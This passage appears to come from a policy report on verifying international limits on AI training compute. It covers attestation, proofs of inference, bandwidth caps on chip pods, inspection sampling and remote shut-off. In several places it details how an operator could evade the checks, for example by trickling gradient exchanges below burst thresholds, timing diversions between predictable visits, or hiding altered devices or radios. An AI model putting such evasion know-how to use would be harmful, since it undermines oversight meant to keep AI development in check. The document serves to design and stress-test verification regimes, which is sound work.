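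Cankaya is more optimistic because an auditor needs to check only a sample of the declared inference. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, setting aside 100 to write proofs would produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the declared inference was false. Cankaya estimates that the same assurance for a model 100 times larger would take about 1,000 GPUs. These estimates extrapolate from results on a fairly small model. The proofs also use whole numbers, and reproducing an AI chip's exact rounding inside them is an unsolved problem.

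### How ready the designs are

Ansari's two taxonomies use the same four ratings: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Ansari rates some of these methods differently in each taxonomy because the two address different questions.

| Method | April 2026, hardware | September 2026, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with a TEE | Requires R&D | Near-term |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Not rated |
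| FlexHEG claims | Requires R&D | Not rated |
| Certificate for each output | Not rated | Requires R&D |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Not rated | Requires R&D |

The April rating for TEEs covers attestation that is strong enough for governance on AI accelerators. The September rating covers only inference and depends mostly on whether the underlying technology is commercially available. Google Cloud, for example, sells TEEs, but none of the AI services that Ansari surveyed offers customers attested inference. The improvement between April and September therefore doesn't mean that anyone solved the security problems.

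In September, "near-term" meant roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" roughly five to ten. Ansari also rated each method against twelve kinds of adversary, from ordinary users to states that run the service themselves. Ansari judged TEE attestation adequate against two of them, and certificates for each output adequate against none and partly effective against six. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person re-rated seven of the twenty methods and agreed on five.

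Mechanisms built into new chips would take the longest to help. The April taxonomy cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Cankaya wants a system that governments could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, but engineers still have to build a prototype and attack it to find out whether that is realistic.

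## Hardware limits that make large training runs impractical

Attestation and compute accounting are meant to establish what chips did. A regime could instead exempt hardware only if its links are too slow for a large training run. The usual design divides the chips into small pods, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to the outside. A pod can serve chatbot users by itself, but the pods can't efficiently train one model together. The verifier has to confirm that the links out of each pod are still slow, which she can do without seeing any code, models or customer data.

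### Features that could earn an exemption

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for technical features that would keep advanced chips from training large models, so that it could exempt chips with those features from its controls (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023). BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 accelerators that exchange data freely with one another, while traffic into or out of the product is capped at 1 gigabyte per second. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to identify one another.

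Three months later, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published a working paper whose subtitle repeats BIS's question almost word for word. They examined which export-control goals such features could serve, how someone might attack the features and how to protect them, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

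The RAND paper introduced the "fixed set", and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it in more detail. Each chip is authorised to connect only to the other chips in its pod. The chips test for changes, such as extra chips or altered firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), and stop working if they find any. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip will communicate with. A regulator could raise the cap for an operator with permission to train. This is more flexible than a fixed set, but an attacker might forge the regulator's instruction.

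The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made a similar suggestion to BIS. *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) outlines a scheme in which chips would need remote approval to work in a cluster above a certain size or link speed.

Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposed rewarding companies that build such chips. Under the January 2025 exception for small quantities, a company in a less trusted country could have received up to 200 H100s a year, or 1,700 if the chips had certified security features, such as fixed sets or bandwidth limits. Exporters would have had to report any successful tampering, and BIS could have withdrawn the certificate. Burga would not offer these terms to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the features. The government has since mostly rescinded the rule that contained the exception, so the proposal would need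 a new legal basis.

All these ideas need features in the chips or in the products that contain them. Scher and Thiergart prefer a limit that operators can add to chips they already have. Special networking equipment would have a physical switch with two settings, very slow and normal speed, and an inspector or a camera could see which setting was on.

### Why slow links hinder training

One common way to divide up a large training run is to give every pod a full copy of the model and train each copy on different text. After each step, the pods average their gradients (the corrections to the parameters) so that the copies stay identical. A model with a trillion parameters has a trillion gradients, which at two bytes each come to 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

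Sending 16 trillion bits takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link and 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. In practice, a pod without a cap uses many fast links at once and finishes in less than 40 seconds. If the computing part of a step takes 10 seconds, waiting for data under a 1-gigabit-per-second cap makes the run about 1,600 times slower. At that rate, the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would take 127 years.

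Inference needs much less traffic than training because only text goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pod of 128 H100s running Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters would receive about 85 kilobytes of text a second. Training the same model needs about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, roughly 1.5 million times as much. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, but only as an illustration.

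That cap already looks too tight for newer hardware. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a pod of 72 recent GPUs could handle about 1.4 megabytes of text a second, 11 times the cap. Training would still need tens of thousands of times more. But unless operators compress the text, the cap would have to rise as inference gets faster. Every increase also helps someone who wants to train.

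### What the limit allows and what it hurts

Operators could still train inside a pod. At the efficiencies assumed earlier, 128 H100s would take about 62 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to complete one of 10^24. BIS's 256 accelerators, if they were H100s, would reach 10^24 in less than four months. Pods of this size therefore suit a limit near 10^26. Enforcing the draft treaty's limit would require smaller pods or additional checks.

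A hospital could easily fine-tune a model in one pod, but a university could not train on 1,000 chips. The limits would also rule out scientific simulations that keep many chips in constant communication. Some inference would become harder or more expensive, because a very large model may not fit in a small pod, and some companies spread one model over dozens or hundreds of chips to serve it more cheaply.

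Images also use more bandwidth than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated one image every two seconds, and traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, close to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. Short videos caused less traffic because each one took much longer to generate.

The most awkward problem is loading the model. At 1 megabit a second, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart would let each pod use its fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The operator could abuse that window to exchange training updates between pods, so it would be safer if the fast setting allowed only incoming data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending new models through a server the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on.

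### Training with less communication

The main objection to bandwidth caps is that pods don't have to exchange gradients after every step. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains alone for perhaps 100 or 500 steps and then shares only the total change in its parameters. The pods can also compress what they share by sending only the largest changes and rounding them heavily.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a language model on two machines. Ordinary training reached a perplexity of 34.1, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. DiLoCo with an exchange every 128 steps scored 35.4 and transferred 94 gigabytes, while the paper's new method scored 35.5 and transferred only 6.7 gigabytes.

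Google's version works with larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes training models of up to 9 billion parameters on chips divided into eight groups. The models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, and training them took roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google designed the method to keep training going when chips fail. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, the chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent under a conventional method. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to improve these methods, whether or not anyone wants to evade a cap.

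The largest model in these experiments, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion word fragments, using computers that volunteers could add or remove at any time. Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs and shared its changes to the model every 30 training steps. At the published settings, each upload was about 2 gigabytes, whereas sending a change to every parameter at two bytes each would have taken 144 gigabytes.

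Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's older Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6. On some other tests, Covenant-72B did slightly worse than Llama 2, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. By the usual rule of thumb, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the draft treaty's limit but less than 0.5 per cent of 10^26.

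The table shows estimates of how many times longer a run would take if these methods worked for a trillion-parameter model. The estimates assume that each step takes 10 seconds of computing and that the pods wait for each exchange to finish. They count only the data each pod sends.

| How pods share updates | Cap of 1 gigabyte a second | Cap of 1 gigabit a second | Cap of 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
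| Every step, in full | 200 times | 1,600 times | 1.6 million times |
| Every 500 steps, in full | 1.4 times | 4.2 times | 3,200 times |
| Every 30 steps, compressed as for Covenant-72B | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 730 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | Almost no delay | 1.03 times | 33 times |

BIS's example cap of 1 gigabyte a second would hardly slow these methods, and a 1-gigabit cap would not be much more effective. The 1-megabit cap still works against every method except the one in the last row, with which the 29-day run would take about 2.6 years. That method compresses more and exchanges less often than Covenant-72B did, which might reduce the model's quality. Scher and Thiergart allowed for 100-fold compression when they chose their cap, but they assumed an exchange every 100 steps instead of every 500.

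The number of pods may be a bigger obstacle for an evader. A site with 100,000 chips in pods of 128 has about 780 pods. Google's main tests used eight groups, and one experiment went up to 16, so these results don't show that hundreds of pods could train separately for long periods and still produce a good model.

A pod may also be too small to hold everything that training keeps in memory. The operator could put different layers of the model in different pods, but each word fragment would then cross the slow links as thousands of numbers. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods arranged this way could train on only 12.5 fragments a second under their cap. Even if the data were compressed 100-fold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B.

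### A prototype and its answers to the objection

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a simple version of the limit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, under Scher's supervision. They used two machines with two A100 GPUs each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while a language model answering questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second.

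They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which easily set off an alarm with a threshold of 1 megabyte a second. They conclude that current low-communication training still looks very different from inference.

Burst detection works reasonably well against a careless evader, but a careful one would send the same data slowly. The prototype also raises an alarm if traffic passes 2 gigabytes in an hour, but an operator could spread the 100 gigabytes over about 50 hours and stay below both thresholds. At that rate, one full exchange for a trillion-parameter model would take 42 days. The protection therefore comes mainly from slowing the exchange, and burst detection is an added benefit.

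Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that an operator could not practically compensate for a reasonable cap by training for longer, because the cap would make training prohibitively slow, for example 100 times slower. They accept that better training methods may eventually work within the limits. They leave open whether the limits would stop reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning that changes only a small set of parameters.

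A bandwidth cap would probably hinder some reinforcement learning, because each round requires a fresh copy of the model, and a trillion-parameter model would take half a year to arrive at 1 megabit a second. But if training changed only a thousandth of the parameters, the update would arrive in 4.4 hours. The cap would not hinder synthetic data generation, because it has to let text leave the pod.

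### What to check after installation

The prototype's monitor runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so an operator could time short bursts to fall between readings. A cap enforced by separate equipment avoids both problems, as long as nobody removes or bypasses it.

The verifier first needs a complete map of the cables, including those in the slower networks that staff use to manage the machines. She also has to know that the networking equipment is labeled correctly, because a supposedly slow cable might be fast. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring the suppliers of this equipment, watching the switches with cameras, and sending inspectors at random times. They also warn about hidden radios. A link of about 500 megabits a second, roughly the speed a 5G phone can reach, might be enough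 for distributed training, so each pod may need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Seals on the enclosures and cable connections would show whether anyone had opened them. Ansari argues that designers of governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because no device is completely tamper-proof. Firmware needs checking as well. The H100 already counts the data passing over its links, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Attestation could confirm that the firmware is an approved version.

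O'Gara and colleagues point out that an evader may not have to alter every chip, because a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between the pods. This weakness makes the checks more important. A 10^26 run in a year would need about 7,900 H100s, which would fill 62 pods. If one altered device per pod is enough, the evader would have to hide 62 devices in a building with 100,000 chips.

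Random visits could find the altered pods if the alterations are visible. An inspector who opened 36 of the 780 pods at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 62 altered pods. She should arrive unannounced, unlike an export officer, so that the operator can't unplug the extra links first. Seals and camera recordings would make a quick clean-up harder, because the operator would have to explain broken seals and missing footage.

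Repairs are another difficulty. If 5 per cent of the chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 needs about 14 replacements a day, and each one may require opening a sealed pod. Restricting chips to a fixed set makes this harder, because the other chips are supposed to reject any chip from outside the set. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question. The verifier could keep staff at the site or let the operator switch off a broken pod until the next visit, but either option would be expensive.

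### How the burden compares with monitoring workloads

Verifying a bandwidth cap takes much less information than monitoring workloads, which requires a steady supply of trustworthy readings or logs and sometimes a way to re-run the operator's work. To check a cap, the verifier examines cables, seals and firmware, and perhaps a record of how much data crossed each link. Network taps can sit in the same places, but they usually collect the data itself, not just its volume.

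The hardware limits that give the operator this privacy also make its data centre less useful. The operator can't move chips freely between inference and large experiments, and it may have to redesign how it serves its biggest models. A company that only runs finished models might readily accept these limits, but a leading developer that uses the same chips for research would probably prefer to have its workloads monitored.

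A cap also would not enforce the American exemption for recommenders. A capped data centre could switch from ranking videos to running a chatbot without rewiring. The cap might also make the permitted retraining of a large recommender too slow to be practical.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that operators can remove the limits they add to existing chips. A government that left the treaty could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run on 100,000 H100s 29 days after reconnecting them. Limits built into new chips would be harder to remove, but they would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

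## How much access a verifier needs

A bandwidth cap keeps the operator's code private but restricts how the operator can use its chips. Most other checks place no limits on the hardware but require the verifier to gather information, by methods ranging from photographing the roof by satellite to re-running the operator's work.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose agreement they need. A government can use satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial records and tips from insiders with little or no access to the suspected country. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that country's consent. Location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use need special hardware, so the countries that make advanced chips would have to agree on rules for building them.

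This division doesn't sort checks by intrusiveness, meaning how far a check exposes secrets, interrupts work, or gives outsiders access or control. Having chips sign a hash of each job requires special hardware but could reveal less to a foreign inspector than a walk through the building would. The table lists nine checks in rough order of intrusiveness. Its second column applies the division by Wasil and colleagues, including to checks they don't discuss.

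| Check | What it needs | What it exposes | Main cost | Whom it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy data | No access | The site's size, heat and power use | Images and analysts | Someone building a secret site or extension |
| Declarations | Consent | Chip numbers and stated uses | Paperwork | An operator whose figures contradict other records |
| Customer records | Consent | Names, contracts and bills | Staff time and customers' trust | A customer using a front company |
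| Visits | Consent | The building, equipment and staff | Inspectors and interrupted work | An owner who has sold, moved or rewired chips |
| External power probes | Consent | The rhythm of each chip's work | Up to one guarded probe per chip | An operator that trains without a good disguise |
| Chip telemetry | Consent, plus special hardware if the operator is a suspect | Each chip's activity, second by second | Little, if the verifier trusts the existing readings | A customer training on rented chips |
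| Signed workload records | Special hardware | Hashes of every job | New hardware and a lot of storage | An operator that edits its logs |
| Recomputation | Consent and trusted computers | Code, model and users' prompts, inside a sealed room | The room, its guards and a few chips | An operator that declares false work |
| Remote disabling | Special hardware | Nothing, but it gives an outsider control | The risk of a mistaken or hostile shutdown | Nobody; it stops a violator already caught |

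### What the less intrusive checks can do

Satellites are most useful for finding buildings. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large data centre, though Wasil and colleagues note that an evader could build underground, pump the heat into a lake or put the data centre inside a power station. The verifier already knows where an exempt site is, and its roof looks much the same whether the chips are training models or serving users. Satellite images might still show a new hall being built next door.

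A verifier can also use news reports and company announcements without anyone's permission. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. One is a database that collects public information on nuclear activities twice a day. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day keeping it in order. A similar database for AI could expose an operator that releases a large new model without having declared any chips that could have trained it.

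Insiders may be even more useful, because outsiders can't see a change from inference to training, but it is hard to hide from the engineers who make it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. If a regulator fined an operator the price of 10,000 H100s, about $310 million, a reward at the same rates would be $31 million to $93 million. An operator can respond by telling very few people about the change, and a state can stop its staff from contacting anyone.

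Declarations cost little, but someone must have the power to demand them. Krawec rates confidential hardware inventories as hard to introduce because no international body can compel AI developers to file them. A government that grants an exemption can require an inventory more easily, by making it a condition of the exemption.

Visits are good for counting chips, but the count can quickly go out of date. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, mentions a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors could detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept activity logs.

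An operator that doesn't want inspectors in the building could send the chips to them. In Shavit's proposal, staff may remove a server's storage and ship the rest to a neutral site, where inspectors check the serial number, read the log and look for tampering. This protects secrets kept in the building but interrupts work. If a site has 10,000 chips, with eight in each server, 300 chips picked at random would come from about 270 servers, about a fifth of the total.

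Telemetry is already spreading for commercial reasons. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and relies on server telemetry and signal delays. Its stated purpose is to check where the chips are, but once a seller can require telemetry for that, adding readings that help distinguish training from inference is easier than building a system from scratch.

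### Checking a sample

A verifier can reduce the burden by looking less often. Suppose she picks chips at random, at random moments, and finds out what each one is doing. If the operator has diverted a share d of the chips, one check misses the diversion with probability 1 − d, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. The chance of catching at least one diverted chip is therefore

1 − (1 − d)^n

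| Share of chips diverted | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 50% | 5 |

Shavit assumes that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so 299 checks would take about a third of an inspector's year.

The formula holds only if every check gives the right answer. If a check detects diverted work only half the time, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299 to find a 1 per cent diversion. False alarms add work. At the 3.06 per cent false alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, 299 checks would produce about nine false alarms and only three real detections, and the verifier would have to investigate all twelve.

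It also assumes that the operator can't tell which chips she will pick. If she names them an hour in advance, the operator can switch those chips back to running the chatbot and leave the others training.

The timing of checks matters as much as their number. An operator could divert every chip for four days a year, which is about 1 per cent of its chip-hours. A verifier who spread 299 checks evenly across the year would probably catch this, but if she made them all on one random day, she would have about a 99 per cent chance of picking a day with no diversion.

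Logs help because each check then covers past as well as present use. With Shavit's memory snapshots, inspectors at a site with 100,000 H100s would need to examine about 60 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days. Catching a run the size of PaLM, about a fiftieth as large, would require examining around 3,000 chips a year, because a smaller run can use fewer chips and leaves fewer snapshots.

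### Visiting at random

Suppose that surprise visits come every 90 days on average and are equally likely on any day, whatever happened the day before. The chance that at least one falls during a diversion lasting t days is

1 − e^(−t/90)

At this rate of visits, the chance of detecting a 30-day diversion is 28 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take a visit every 10 days on average. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises the diversion on arrival and that the operator has no time to hide it.

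If the operator knows that visits come exactly 90 days apart, it can start a 30-day run the day after a visit and finish two months before the next. The chance of detection falls from 28 per cent to zero, even though the number of visits is the same.

Partial knowledge of the inspection schedule also helps the operator. If the inspector visits on one random day each quarter and comes on the tenth day, the operator knows that no inspection will come in the remaining 80 days. Yearly quotas have the same weakness. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 inspections a year, so a country that had just received its eighteenth knew that no more would come until the next year.

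Truly random visits avoid this, but their timing would look strange. Some sites would receive two visits in a week, and about one in seven gaps between visits would last more than six months. A regulator would have to explain to an angry operator, and perhaps to its own legislature, that the uneven timing was deliberate.

Inspectors could also stay permanently. Wasil and colleagues point out that START I, an earlier arms treaty, provided for continuous monitoring of some facilities. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people, and employing them would cost little compared with a $310 million cluster. The inspector on duty could stop anyone from removing chips or bypassing a meter, but would still need readings or logs to tell what the chips were computing.

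### One exempt site under four regimes

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s that are exempt only for inference. Its operator keeps half of them running a popular chatbot, because users would notice if it stopped working. It secretly uses the other 5,000 for training, at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The table shows what happens as the verifier adds each layer of checks.

| Regime | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
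|---|---|---|
| Declarations alone | Finishes in 6 days | Finishes in 19 months |
| Surprise visits added, every 90 days on average | 6% chance of a visit during the run | 99.8% chance of a visit during the run |
| Power probes or trusted telemetry added on every chip | Probably flagged within a day; with a disguise that works, finishes in 8 to 19 days | Probably flagged within a day; with a disguise that works, finishes in 2 to 5 years |
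| Signed records and recomputation added | Takes nearly 9 months, using only unexplained time | Takes about 73 years, using only unexplained time |

If the verifier has only declarations, the operator can report the 5,000 chips as spare capacity for busy hours. The verifier can compare this with the chatbot's public user numbers, but such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Both runs can finish unless an employee talks. The declaration still has some value, because a court can punish the operator for making a false statement to hide the diversion.

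Surprise visits work well against the long run but poorly against the short one. The 99.8 per cent is only the chance that an inspector arrives during the long run. If guards delay her at the gate for ten minutes, the operator can stop the job, and managed access may prevent her from searching the storage for data it left behind.

Probes and telemetry monitor every chip all the time, so the operator can't wait for the inspector to leave and has to disguise the training instead. The times in the table are based on an assumed slowdown of 28 to 69 per cent from the disguise, the range that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. The operator could also use the 5,000 chips to generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts for training elsewhere, which a training detector would miss.

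The last regime assumes that the operator can explain 99 per cent of its chip-hours and that 3,000 re-runs find nothing wrong. The re-runs limit false entries to about 0.1 per cent of the declared work. Together with the unexplained 1 per cent, this leaves roughly 79,000 chip-hours a month for a secret run. The operator might free many more by declaring wasteful calculations that it never performs, and re-running a sample may not expose this. Generating synthetic data could also pass, because the records would truthfully describe it as inference. Nobody has yet built the full system of signed records that this regime needs.

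Surprise visits with access to logs may therefore be enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a site of this size. A limit of 10^24 FLOP needs at least continuous readings, which the verifier would have to act on within days.

### Trade secrets and users' privacy

Operators have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their models, code and customers' data, and supporters of verification accept this. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to computation that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and would use technology to check the operator's records without revealing them.

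Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no forbidden training is happening, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. This works best for checks in the middle of the ranking. A power probe, for example, can reveal a training pattern without revealing the content of users' conversations. Recomputation is harder to defend, because real users' prompts have to enter the sealed room. Sampling keeps the number of prompts small, so the treaty body will probably not pick any given user's conversation, but that may not reassure users much.

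Shavit rejects extending hardware checks to personal computers because it would mean policing what individuals do on their own machines, which he considers ethically unacceptable.

### Security holes and remote shut-off

Nvidia objects most strongly to remote control. In August 2025, its chief security officer argued in the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in way to disable GPUs would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a stolen shutdown command could do a lot of damage. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

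Its main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

CNAS agrees that the Clipper chip was a bad design but says built-in controls need not resemble it. A better example, it says, is Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that allows only legitimate system software to run on an iPhone and protects the owner's privacy. CNAS argues that a well-designed mechanism could let an outsider verify how a chip is used without secret monitoring or a back door.

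The two sides are partly talking about different things. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and it supports monitoring software that customers choose to use. A signed workload record that the operator agreed to keep is closer to that software than to a kill switch. If an attacker breaks the record system, the verifier may receive false records, but the medical scanner keeps working. Nvidia has also moved some way from its 2025 position with Fleet Intelligence, since the affected cloud companies will know about the tool but can't decline it.

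CNAS also discusses offline licensing, in which a chip uses up a licence as it works and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. This requires no shutdown command that a hacker could steal. But the owner still depends on whoever issues the next licence, and a government could shut down a data centre by not renewing its licences.

China's government objects to less intrusive measures too. In the summer of 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that the regulator was the Cyberspace Administration and that it asked about back doors. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors. Location tracking reveals much less than a workload record,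 so if China won't accept tracking by an American company, it is unlikely to accept workload records.

One reply is to separate verification from enforcement. Baker and colleagues would treat tools that do both with caution, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A device that can send signed reports but can't receive commands should also be easier to accept.

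Reciprocity may matter more than the design of the verification scheme. Shavit notes that Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Under an American export exemption, US officials may ask to see how a Chinese company uses its chips, but Chinese officials get no right to inspect American data centres in return.

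### Cost, and other uses of the data

Verification may impose larger burdens than the price of the equipment. Shavit worries that compliance would be too expensive for teaching and small research projects, so he would like to exempt some chips from monitoring. CNAS warns that rushing untested mechanisms into chips could force a choice between security and usability.

CNAS and Baker et al. both reply that the current alternative is also expensive. Governments that can't check how a chip is used tend to restrict sales to whole countries, so chip makers lose revenue and harmless customers can't buy chips. Verification could pay for itself if it led governments to relax those restrictions. An operator has less reason to pay for it if the government takes the data but keeps the restrictions.

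Others could also use the data for purposes other than verification. Customer lists would interest competitors and tax authorities, and a month of power readings might reveal that a company is about to release a model. A foreign intelligence service would want all of it. Krawec suggests that operators file hardware inventories privately with a central authority, as countries do with their nuclear declarations. A regime could also require the authority to delete data it no longer needs, but old records become more useful as detection methods improve. An inspector who deletes them after 90 days can't search them for signs of a disguise that researchers discover the following year.

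### Early warning, or proof against a state

Wasil and colleagues call the methods that need no access a "valuable starting point" and expect that combining methods will cover the gaps in each. Krawec draws a similar conclusion from the IAEA's practice of comparing countries' own reports with inspection results and public information. On this view, a coarse check only has to raise suspicion, and the verifier can save intrusive checks for suspicious sites. This is a sensible way to supervise companies, especially those with staff who might report violations and customers they need to keep.

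Verification with limited access is much weaker against a determined state. Wasil and colleagues say that no-access methods have limited ability to detect software-level violations and concerted concealment, and diversion inside an exempt site can involve both. CNAS says that commercial hardware mechanisms would have to be significantly stronger to resist a well-resourced attacker. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, so he wants inspectors to examine a sample of chips for damage.

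Combining checks helps less if the same people can defeat all of them. Suppose three checks each miss half of all diversions. If the checks fail independently, all three miss only one diversion in eight. But a government could order the staff to keep quiet, tamper with the meter and rewrite the logs, and then the second and third checks might add almost nothing to the first.

The disagreement also depends on how much risk a violator will take. Shavit assumes a violator that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. A 28 per cent chance of meeting an inspector might deter a company that could lose its entire supply of chips, but it might not deter a state that expected a decisive military advantage from the model.

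A coarse warning is more useful if the verifier can demand a closer look and treat refusal as evidence of guilt, as Shavit proposes by analogy with financial audits. The closer look would have to happen quickly, because the smaller run takes six days at the site with 10,000 chips. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a government can take almost that long to open an undeclared site.
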